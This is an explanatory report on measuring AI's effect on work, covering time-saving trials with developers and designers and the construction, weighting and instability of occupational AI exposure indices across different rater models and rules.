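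The true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The trial therefore lost some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Becker and colleagues call their results "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025.

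Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI made participants three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Participants also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI was slowing developers down. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but the trial gives good reason to distrust estimates of this kind. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

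Estimates from records of AI use have a similar bias. In February, METR (2026) had an AI model read the coding sessions of seven staff members and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The method probably overstates the savings, because the records leave out tasks people did without AI. People also tend to do the work they specialise in, so they would have needed less time without AI than a typical engineer.

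### Trials and data from other workplaces

Software is only one kind of work, and software developers adopted AI early. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which builds app and website designs from written instructions. They work for Figma, which sells it. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and gave half of each group access to Figma Make. Everyone had to make the same three changes to a social media app: a dark version, a new menu item, and a comment panel that opened with a click. A moderator stopped the clock only when the design matched a picture of the target, so the times include fixing the AI's mistakes.

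Among the people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of the gain came from the product managers, who saved time on the simpler changes. The designers saved time only on the hardest change, and their overall saving wasn't statistically significant. This fits the formula, since a designer can make a simple change by hand almost as fast as the tool can. But the 20% may be too high for ordinary design work, because everyone had a picture of the right answer, which made checking easy. It would also be too high if people who struggled with the tool were more likely to give up.

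*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites several trials in other fields in which less experienced workers gained most and one in which more experienced workers did. Who gains most seems to depend on the tool, so a firm can't assume that a saving measured on beginners will hold for its senior staff.

A tool that saves one worker time can also create extra work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of software work at 718 firms to compare those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that hadn't yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the early adopters may have differed in other ways. After firms adopted AI agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are sets of changes for colleagues to review. Reviews then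 took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Measuring only the developers' output would have overestimated what the firms gained.

Savings are smaller still across a wide range of work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) uses survey responses to estimate time savings for 156 work tasks. The average saving was 1.9%. Problem-solving and data analysis, the closest match to the analyst's sales forecasts, had the largest saving at 11.8%, equal to a speed-up of 1.13. The formula gives almost the same speed-up for GPT-5, but two such different methods could easily agree by chance. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mostly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints.

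None of these results comes close to the 57% cut in time that a speed-up of 2.3 implies. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier trial that found a cut of up to 55%, but it tested AI tools from 2023 on programming tasks, and later results have mostly been smaller. Most of the evidence concerns models older than GPT-5.5, so it can't rule out a speed-up of 2.3 for today's models, but it does show that people's own estimates are often too high.

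Newer models may save considerably more time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI by giving everyone an AI model. In this pilot, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and they had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 over the older model. Part of the reason may be that the result is quick to review, since anyone can check it by timing the program. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working alone.

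## How task ratings become an exposure score for an occupation

GDPval tests AI on work from 44 occupations, while O\*NET lists more than 900, and the trials of time saved cover even fewer kinds of work. To get a figure for every job in the country, researchers use exposure indices, which match what AI can do, or might soon do, with what each occupation involves. The indices differ mainly in where their information about AI comes from: benchmarks, patents, judgments of individual tasks, or records of what people ask chatbots to do.

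### Abilities and patents

Benchmarks feed most directly into exposure scores that are based on human abilities. Felten, Raj and Seamans published one such score, the AI Occupational Exposure index, in 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a 2026 guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, they asked people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether each of ten AI applications was related to the abilities that workers need. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that the respondents connected with AI. An analyst, who needs mathematical reasoning and written comprehension, should therefore score higher than a roofer, who needs balance and stamina. In the same year, Tolan and colleagues matched AI benchmarks to workers' tasks through the cognitive abilities that both require.

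Scoring occupations by the abilities they require lets researchers cover jobs that no benchmark tests, because a short list of abilities turns up in almost every job. But this method assumes that AI's skill carries over from one use of an ability to another, as people's skill tends to. Someone who reads a newspaper well can usually read a lease too. GPT-5.5's scores of 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggest that AI's skill in one kind of professional work is a poor guide to its skill in another. Felten, Raj and Seamans' respondents also judged only whether an application was related to an ability, not how well any AI system performed.

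Their index describes AI as of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, yet *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses it as the main measure in a study of generative AI and the returns to schooling and experience. The index's age has one advantage in such a study, because later chatbot use cannot have influenced the scores.

Webb (2020) compared the text of patents with descriptions of workers' tasks. An occupation scores high when patents describe tasks its workers do. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) lists separate scores from this work for AI, software and robotics. Patents cover both physical and office work, but they record what inventors wanted to protect, whether or not the invention worked or sold.

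### The 2023 task ratings

The most widely used scores rest on ratings of individual tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a large language model (LLM) would let a worker finish a task in half the time or less at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Their rubric has four labels:

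- E0, not exposed: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, directly exposed: the model alone, in a chat window, can at least halve the time.
- E2, exposed with extra software: the model alone can't halve the time, but software that somebody could build on top of it would.
- E3, exposed with image capabilities: the time falls by half only if the system can also work with images.

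Eloundou and colleagues counted E3 together with E2 in all their results. A task on which AI saves 30% of the time counts as unexposed, since every other label requires the time to fall by half. The savings of around 20% in the recent trials with software developers and product designers would therefore not make a task exposed. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

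The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the models well but didn't come from a wide range of occupations. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", general descriptions that several occupations can share. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who emails an order confirmation. The raters mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. They later added ratings for particular tasks where the results disagreed strongly. An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks separately, with the occupation shown.

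The human raters and GPT-4 judged what an LLM could do from a line of text describing each task, without measuring how long the task took with AI. They had to assume an LLM with no access to recent facts and room for only 2,000 words of input. For some tasks, it was unclear what "could" should mean. Human and GPT-4 ratings tended to diverge on tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgment, and on tasks that other software already automates, such as making reservations. The task of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies received the highest rating, presumably because an LLM could write the message, although the law may not let it give the authorization.

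### From task ratings to an occupation's score

To get from tasks to an occupation, researchers add up the task scores and weight each one by the share of working time that the task takes:

exposure = sum over all tasks of (time share × task score)

An E1 task scores 1, an E0 task scores 0, and an E2 or E3 task scores δ, a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Eloundou and colleagues report three versions, with δ at 0, 0.5 and 1. They use 0.5 by default because someone has to invest in the extra software before workers can benefit from it.

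Suppose the analyst spends 40% of the week writing commentary and spreadsheet formulas, work that an LLM can speed up directly. Collecting figures from the shops' sales systems takes another 30%, and an LLM can speed that up only if someone connects it to those systems. Visits to shop owners take the remaining 30% and are not exposed. The score is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × δ + 0.30 × 0, so it is 0.40 if δ is 0, 0.55 if δ is 0.5, and 0.70 if δ is 1.

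The middle figure, 0.55, is a compromise between counting the software-dependent work in full and ignoring it. It doesn't mean that AI can do 55% of the analyst's job or save 55% of the time. If the ratings are right and the analyst uses an LLM wherever it is directly useful, the analyst saves at least half of the 40%, or a fifth of the week. With the extra software as well, the saving rises to at least 35% of the week.

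Exposure scores depend heavily on the choice of δ. In the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 with δ at 0, 0.30 at 0.5 and 0.46 at 1. Eloundou and colleagues' best-known result, that 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, uses a δ of 0.5. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the GPT-4 version of the scores for different values of δ. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with δ at 0, 36.2 million at 0.5 and 74.1 million at 1.

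Researchers can check whether the software that raters imagined in 2023 has since come onto the market, although the credit for software that still doesn't exist is, as Mouchel and colleagues write, "a choice that no data can settle". Their own ratings, for example, count a task as directly exposed if a current AI system can do it by browsing the web and working in ordinary office programs. Some of the analyst's 30% might therefore move from E2 to E1 without anybody changing δ.

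The time shares are also estimates. Eloundou and colleagues didn't use time at all, but gave O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Ignoring time can make a job look more or less exposed than it is. If the analyst's directly exposed work were two of ten core tasks, it would contribute 0.20 to the score, although it takes up 40% of the week. Eloundou and colleagues note that their method gives barbers a fairly high score, and they attribute this to not weighting tasks by importance. A barber's O\*NET entry presumably lists several clerical tasks as well as haircuts, which fill most of the day.

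Mouchel and colleagues took their task shares from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. These match the shares of time spent on each task only if all tasks take about equally long. For example, a five-minute phone call that an analyst makes ten times a day would get far more weight than a report that takes a whole afternoon once a week.

BLS also lists as a limitation in its guide that all five indices treat the parts of a job as independent of one another.

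### Anthropic's observed exposure

Ratings made in 2023 can't show whether anyone uses AI for a task. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tried to add this information for Anthropic with a measure they call observed exposure. They combined the 2023 ratings with records of work-related conversations with Claude and of requests that other companies' software sends to it. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for a single task as

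observed exposure of a task = U × F × A

U is 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of the task, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if Eloundou and colleagues rated the task E1, E2 or E3 (a rating of 0.5 or more), and 0 if they rated it E0. A ranges from 0.5 to 1, depending on how people use Claude. Fully automated use gets a weight of 1, and use that only helps the worker gets 0.5. The occupation's score is again an average weighted by time, and Claude estimated the time shares.

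Suppose analysts spend 25% of the week writing commentary with Claude's help, and a program that calls Claude produces the spreadsheet formulas, which take 15%. The records show no use of Claude to collect figures from the shops' systems. The analysts' observed exposure is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1, or 0.275. If firms buy software in which Claude collects the figures automatically, the score rises by 0.30 to 0.575. Collecting the figures depends on extra software, but it now counts in full because F is the same for E1 and E2 tasks.

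The visits to shop owners can't raise the analyst's observed exposure. The 2023 raters put that task in E0, so F would stay at 0 even if an AI system took over the visits and the records showed a million uses. The analyst's observed exposure therefore can't exceed 0.70, the score from the 2023 ratings with δ at 1. It can show that people use AI less than the ratings suggest, but not that the ratings were too low.

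The two measures are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 ratings identify tasks with positive observed exposure. Given one task with observed exposure and one without, the ratings rank the exposed task higher 76.6% of the time, counting ties as half right. Among tasks that pass the filter, the figure is 54.3%, barely better than guessing. The ratings separate tasks that AI can't help with from the rest, as the filter guarantees, but they hardly show which of the remaining tasks people use Claude for.

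The filter may not have distorted the results much so far. Massenkoff and McCrory report that only 3% of Claude's recorded use involved tasks rated E0, so most of the agreement would probably exist without the filter. The distortion could grow as AI takes on work that seemed out of reach in 2023. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which also uses the task scores, cautions that observed exposure is "not simply observed adoption".

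Massenkoff and McCrory found that the 2023 ratings give computer and mathematical occupations a score of 94%, while their observed exposure is 33%. They conclude that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability". But part of this gap comes from the weights. If programmers used Claude for every exposed task, but always as a helper, A would be 0.5 for each task and observed exposure would be at most 50%. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, including how much more weight to give automation. The ranking of occupations changed very little under many of the alternatives they tried, but the scores themselves could still depend on these choices.

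A score of zero is also hard to interpret. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the records. People in other jobs may use a different company's AI, such as lawyers, who Mouchel and colleagues note often use specialised legal services. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. An office clerk's tasks may miss the threshold because few clerks use Claude, even if Claude would do those tasks well.

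### Microsoft's applicability score

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft built a usage measure that doesn't depend on the 2023 ratings. They used 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. It classified the user's goal and the chatbot's actions separately. If someone asks how to fix a fridge, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the chatbot only explains how. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities didn't overlap.

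An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of all the activity in the conversations. Its contribution is then

completion rate × scope share × importance to the occupation

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot did what the user asked. The scope share is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity has a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 50%, it contributes 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, times its importance. Tomlinson and colleagues add up these contributions separately for the users' goals and the chatbot's actions, then average the two totals.

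The score includes a measure of success, which observed exposure lacks, but a language model estimated that success. On another set of conversations, the model's judgments agreed only weakly with people's, and people agreed only weakly with each other. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered, and they say that comparisons between occupations are more meaningful than the scores themselves.

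The applicability scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings. This is better evidence for the ratings than their agreement with observed exposure, because no filter forces the applicability scores to match the ratings. The scores are based on conversations with a free consumer chatbot, so many of the conversations were unrelated to anyone's job. A student who asks for help with an essay can raise the scores of every occupation that involves writing. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) has since applied the same score to conversations with Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot.

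### Whether any index uses measured performance

None of the five indices in BLS's guide compares an AI system's work with a professional's. The older ability-based measures partly used benchmarks, but those tests didn't measure AI against professionals in the occupation. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) scores skills instead of tasks and counts a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model could use for it. Anthropic's Economic Index report accounts for how often Claude succeeds when estimating the share of each occupation that Claude covers, but its evidence comes from users' conversations with Claude, not from a comparison with experts.

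*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) builds a newer index using a question much like GDPval's. It splits O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and uses three language models to rate each one on how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete it to a professional standard without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs, for example, physical presence or trust. The models rated every subtask for four stages of AI, from the time before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026, so an occupation's score can change as AI improves. But the ratings are based on descriptions of the work, and nobody checked them by having AI do the work.

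| Index | Information about AI | Who or what judged it | Date of the AI information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | ten AI applications, matched to abilities | survey respondents | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | whether an LLM could halve the time for a task | people who knew LLMs well, and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | use of Claude, filtered by the 2023 ratings | Claude | 2025, with ratings from 2023 |
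| Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot conversations | mainly GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Dominski and colleagues | three ratings of each subtask | three language models | four stages up to 2026 |

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) comes closest to using win-or-tie rates directly. It credits an AI system with value and time saved when the system's work wins or ties, and with nothing when it loses. It does this for each category of occupation, but it aims to measure how much value AI produces per unit of energy. It finds that a high win-or-tie rate alone doesn't determine how much time AI saves, which fits the review-and-redo formula.

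That formula lets us apply the 2023 rubric's test to measured results. With one try, the expert's time falls by half only if M + R + (1 − w) × H is no more than H / 2, so w must be at least 1/2 + (M + R) / H. With GPT-5's average times on GDPval, that minimum is about 78%. GPT-4o (12.5%) and GPT-5 (39%) fall far short. GPT-5.5 passes with 84.9%, but only if ties count as successes.

On this test, GDPval's tasks would have been E0 on average until 2026, although raters had already judged in 2023 that LLMs could speed up much of the work in digital occupations. The raters may still have been right, because a GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours, while many O\*NET tasks are as small as answering a routine email, and an LLM may have halved the time for those from the start. The raters were also allowed to imagine extra software. Still, the result shows that a judgment of what AI could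 do can be years ahead of a measurement.

A measured index wouldn't need a threshold, because it could use the time saved directly. Suppose that 70% of the analyst's work is like GDPval's tasks, and that the average times apply to it. GPT-5 saves 11% of the time on such tasks and GPT-5.5 saves 57%, so the analyst's score would be 0.08 with GPT-5 and 0.40 with GPT-5.5. The 2023 ratings give 0.55 in both cases. Only the measured score would reflect the improvement, but it would also have the formula's weaknesses, especially the uncertain time for checking.

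Coverage is the main obstacle, since GDPval includes only about 5% of O\*NET's occupations. For those, Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates by occupation and sector. The strongest models are close to parity with human workers in government, retail and wholesale trade, and well behind in some other sectors. Tomlinson and colleagues make a related objection to benchmarks like this one, which test success more thoroughly than usage records do, but on tasks written for the test that may not resemble what people use AI for.

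For now, GDPval may be more useful for checking the ratings than for replacing them. Its requests correspond to O\*NET task statements, so a researcher could test whether AI wins more often on tasks that the 2023 raters labelled E1 than on those labelled E2 or E0. The public set covers 208 O\*NET tasks, which is too few for judging single occupations but might be enough for comparing the three groups.

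## How much exposure scores depend on the rater and the rules

To check GPT-4's exposure ratings from 2023, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, rate the same O\*NET tasks with the same rubric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn*, report that the average exposure score in this test ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels. Two raters assigning labels at random, in the proportions GPT-4 used in 2023, would agree on about 39%.

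Two accounts of the study differ on what its 14% to 51% range measures. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with high exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that are exposed, and gives the share of high-risk occupations as 3% to 51%. Northwestern's version fits the study's abstract, which reports a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure.

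The gaps for single occupations can be larger. The Financial Times article *Who decides which jobs AI will take* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%. Part of the rise since 2023 may reflect real progress, because the newer models' training data describes abilities that GPT-4 lacked. Progress can't explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, which both came out in 2025. Claude rated jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. Both ratings are defensible, since supervising workers can mean anything from drawing up a rota to settling an argument.

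The choice of rater also changed the estimated effect of AI on employment. Yin and colleagues compared employment changes in more and less exposed US counties. Higher exposure was associated with a statistically significant fall in employment when one model rated exposure, but the estimate was positive and not significant when another did. Yin's opinion piece describes this as a switch from predicted losses to predicted gains. That is too strong, because an insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect. Still, a researcher using only one rater could have found either clear evidence of job losses or none in the same employment data.

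### Levels and rankings

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on British jobs in *Nine Raters, One Index*. They had nine AI models rate 44 work activities, such as solving problems or writing long documents, in each of 25 groups of occupations. They then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

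The average job's score varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A cut-off at 0.5 magnifies small differences because many jobs score just below it, so a slightly more generous rater moves many of them above it. The order of the ratings also varied less than the headline counts. The rank correlation between any two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81.

Henseke and colleagues measured how closely rankings of work match when one part of the rating process changes, on a scale where 1 means the order is the same.

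| What changed between ratings | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Only random variation between runs (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Only random variation between runs (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.845 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 |

Moving from one Google model to the next changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging the ratings of all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96.

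Exposure scores also depend on the rules. Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI saved a quarter of the time, instead of half as in the original 2023 rubric. Raising the threshold to half cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left the ranking of jobs almost unchanged. Using the original rubric, which asks for one label per task instead of a probability for each label, changed the ranking much more. The same model's ratings under the two rubrics had an agreement of only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

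Northwestern reports that the rankings in Yin and colleagues' study "barely correlate". This may be because the study used the single-label rubric, where changing a borderline judgment moves a task's score by at least half a point. Henseke and colleagues used probabilities and broad groups of occupations, which smooth out such jumps. How steady a ranking is therefore depends on how researchers ask for the ratings and whether they rank broad groups or single occupations.

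Raters can agree closely when the rules are detailed, as they are for Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index. It estimates how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Tasks that require a human body, about 44% of the total, score zero. The rest get marks from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as how easily someone can check the result. When two other AI models repeated the ratings, their occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with the originals.

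Much of that agreement may come from the rule about bodies, which the three models applied in the same way to about 94% of tasks or more. Comparing the new index with the 2023 scores suggests that such a rule can raise agreement considerably. Across all tasks, the new index correlates at 0.91 with GPT-4's ratings from 2023. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink drop the physical tasks, that correlation falls to 0.38, and the correlation with the human ratings from 2023 is slightly negative. Musicians and chief executives score high in 2023 and low on the new index, while the reverse is true of power plant operators and railroad conductors. The two indices measure different things, so both could be right. But a high correlation across all occupations can mean only that both indices separate office work from manual work.

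### How much to count software that doesn't exist yet

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi tested the rules on all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and updated the 2023 rubric to describe the AI agents of 2026. Each model rated every task twice, once from the description alone and once with added evidence: up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, and facts about the occupation's working conditions. The models also had to split each task into parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time.

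Mouchel and colleagues found that six of the seven models, when given evidence, rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023. The models differed most from GPT-4 on tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to work with images. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in this category, while the seven models put 12% to 24% there.

The weight δ, which sets how much these tasks count, therefore has a large effect on the comparison. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. For the last column, Mouchel and colleagues calibrated the ratings by weighting the seven models so that the combined score came as close as possible to Anthropic's observed exposure.

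| δ | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models with evidence | Seven models with evidence, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The newer ratings classify more workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do if only direct exposure counts, but far fewer if software-dependent tasks count in full. The analyst who prepares sales forecasts scores 0.40 + 0.30 × δ, where δ is the weight given to software-dependent tasks. The analyst therefore counts as exposed once δ passes one third, although neither the job nor the AI has changed.

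No data can settle the right value of δ, but Henseke and colleagues estimated which value best matches workers' reports of using AI, and got about a third for their main rater. For most of the nine raters, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the usual 0.5. These estimates describe how people used AI in 2023 and 2024, so a government planning ten years ahead can't use them to decide how much weight to give software that firms may build in the meantime.

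The order of occupations depends less on δ. The rank correlation between the calibrated scores and the 2023 scores is at least 0.86 for every value of δ in the table except zero, where it is 0.54.

### Exposure and office work

Even if all raters agree on a score, it may measure something other than AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI* (Rai, 2026) compared three indices with a simple measure of how much each of 773 occupations relies on cognitive abilities. The correlation was 0.85 for Felten, Raj and Seamans' index and 0.70 for GPT-4's 2023 ratings. Both indices correlated strongly and negatively with manual ability, and their correlation with each other was 0.86. Webb's patent score was almost unrelated to either, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.03.

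Felten, Raj and Seamans' index combines ratings for ten AI applications, but Rai found that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in those ratings. The index therefore contains much less information about particular kinds of AI than ten independent ratings would.

Rai considers this a problem of construct validity. One could object that language models are good at cognitive work, so an accurate exposure score ought to correlate with it. The correlations alone don't show that the other scores are wrong or that Webb's patent score is right. Rai notes that nobody has tested the patent score's construct validity either.

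The overlap is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the scores to detect AI's effects. Suppose firms cut office jobs because borrowing has become more expensive. Office jobs score high on exposure, so exposed occupations will lose jobs relative to unexposed ones, and a researcher could easily attribute the loss to AI. The same would happen after any other change that affects office work more than manual work, such as the spread of remote work.

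Henseke and colleagues found this problem in British job adverts. After 2022, new adverts fell about 13% further in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, and there was a fall whichever of the nine raters' scores they used. But across occupations, exposure correlated at 0.82 with the share of people who mainly work from home. When they allowed for changes linked to remote work, adverts for exposed occupations rose significantly using seven of the raters' scores and fell slightly using the other two, and the average was indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for remote work removes most of what the raters agree on, so the results then depend on where they differ.

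The results for pay depended much less on the rater. With each of the nine raters' scores, the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was about 2% narrower after 2022. But the gap had started to narrow before ChatGPT came out, so this consistent result isn't good evidence of an AI effect either.

Controlling for the cognitive content of jobs helps separate AI's effect from other changes in office work, but if AI mainly affects cognitive work, the control also removes part of AI's real effect. A Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), faces this problem. The study's findings on employment hold up with other exposure measures and with controls for interest rates and remote work, but weaken with a control for education. That could mean that AI isn't the cause, or that AI mostly affects educated workers.

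### Whether evidence improves the ratings

In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argued in May that researchers should base the scores on outside evidence, let anyone inspect the reasoning behind them, and redo them regularly.

In their first results, changing only the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers changed the label for more than 20% of tasks without evidence and fewer than 1.6% with it. When the two methods disagreed, AI judges and people preferred the label with evidence in over 72% of cases. But stable answers can be consistently wrong, and an explanation that cites sources may look better whether or not the label is correct. In November the same researchers said they did not treat such comparisons as evidence, because they had selected the test cases instead of drawing them at random.

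A more demanding test in their November paper checks whether the scores rank tasks that people use Claude for above tasks they don't. The 2023 ratings ranked 76.6% of these pairs of tasks correctly. The seven models ranked 81.3% correctly without evidence and 79.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were slightly worse at separating physical tasks from other tasks when they had evidence, but they beat the 2023 ratings with or without it.

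Evidence had a much larger effect on the level of the scores. Before any calibration, it cut the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. It also brought the spacing between occupations closer to that of observed exposure, raising the correlation from 0.60 to 0.66, but the order of occupations matched no better than before. The test can't separate the effects of the articles, the working conditions and the instructions, because Mouchel and colleagues added them all at once.

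The ranking improved because seven newer models rated the tasks under an updated rubric. Among the tasks that the 2023 ratings already counted as exposed, the seven models without evidence reached 65.3%, compared with 54.3% for the 2023 ratings. Part of the gain comes from averaging seven ratings, which gives a finer scale, but some of it remains when Mouchel and colleagues round the averages to the three values the 2023 ratings can take.

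These tests all measure accuracy against recorded use of Claude, which is a poor standard. A task may be missing from the records because AI can't help with it, or because the people who do it use another product. Calibration builds this weakness into the scores. About 92% of tasks have no recorded use, so the calculation favours whichever model gives the lowest ratings, and one model, Qwen3, received about half the total weight. Yin and Ogut found that changing only the usage data changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of up to 1.9. Data from the consumer and business versions of Claude gave estimates with opposite signs.

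When exposure scores are updated regularly, a rise from one year to the next may reflect better AI or a more generous rater. For this reason, Yin and colleagues warn against simply running an old rubric through a new model. One way around this problem is to have the same raters judge several generations of AI, as Dominski, Boes and Lee do for their index.

The demand that people be able to inspect the scores has the clearest benefit. Mouchel and colleagues could calculate the results for every value of δ because they had stored each model's answer for each task. Readers can also look into surprising changes. Court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings to 0.21 in the calibrated scores, and market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters do much of their work live in a courtroom, which may explain the fall, but someone who knows the job could read the models' reasons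 and disagree. Mouchel and colleagues say that people with experience in the occupations still need to check their labels in this way.

### Where the indices agree

Recent indices agree most about broad groups of occupations. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, finds that scores vary widely with the method but that higher-skilled and better-paid work scores highest. The three models in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's test all ranked computer and mathematical occupations first, office support second and construction last. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found a gap of 37 percentile points between the two higher-skilled groups of occupations and the two lower-skilled ones, and the gap was at least 31 points for every rater.

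The raters agreed less on the order within the exposed group. Seven of the nine placed managers and professionals above the next group, which includes clerical workers, and two reversed the order. Media professionals ranked anywhere from first to fifteenth out of 78 occupations, while elementary construction workers always ranked 72nd or lower.

AI raters could still agree because they share a mistake. Their training data probably includes many of the same articles about which jobs AI will change, and adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Henseke and colleagues' index provides a partial check on GPT-4, because it has a correlation of about 0.75 with both GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings from 2023.

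Workers' own reports are a more independent check on exposure scores. Henseke and colleagues used a national survey that asked people whether they used AI software at work. In comparisons between a worker who used AI and one who didn't, the AI user had the higher exposure score about 72% of the time. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, estimated use rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, while in the least exposed fifth it stayed below 10%. Exposure didn't predict the use of automated machinery, as expected for a score meant to measure exposure to language models. However, about a third of the link between exposure and AI use disappeared once Henseke and colleagues allowed for the other digital tools people used, so the score partly measures how much of a job is done on a computer.

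## How the tasks within a job depend on one another

An exposure score is a sum of task scores weighted by working time, so each task's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Anyone who reads the score as a forecast assumes that if AI takes over 90% of a job, employers will need 90% less of the worker's time.

Dario Amodei suggested a different outcome in May 2026. According to the University of Toronto economist Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The remaining tenth could grow to fill the working day, and each person would achieve far more. Gans points out that lawyers in this position might instead have less legal work to do, and firms would then need fewer of them. The outcome depends partly on demand and partly on how the remaining tenth relates to the rest of the job.

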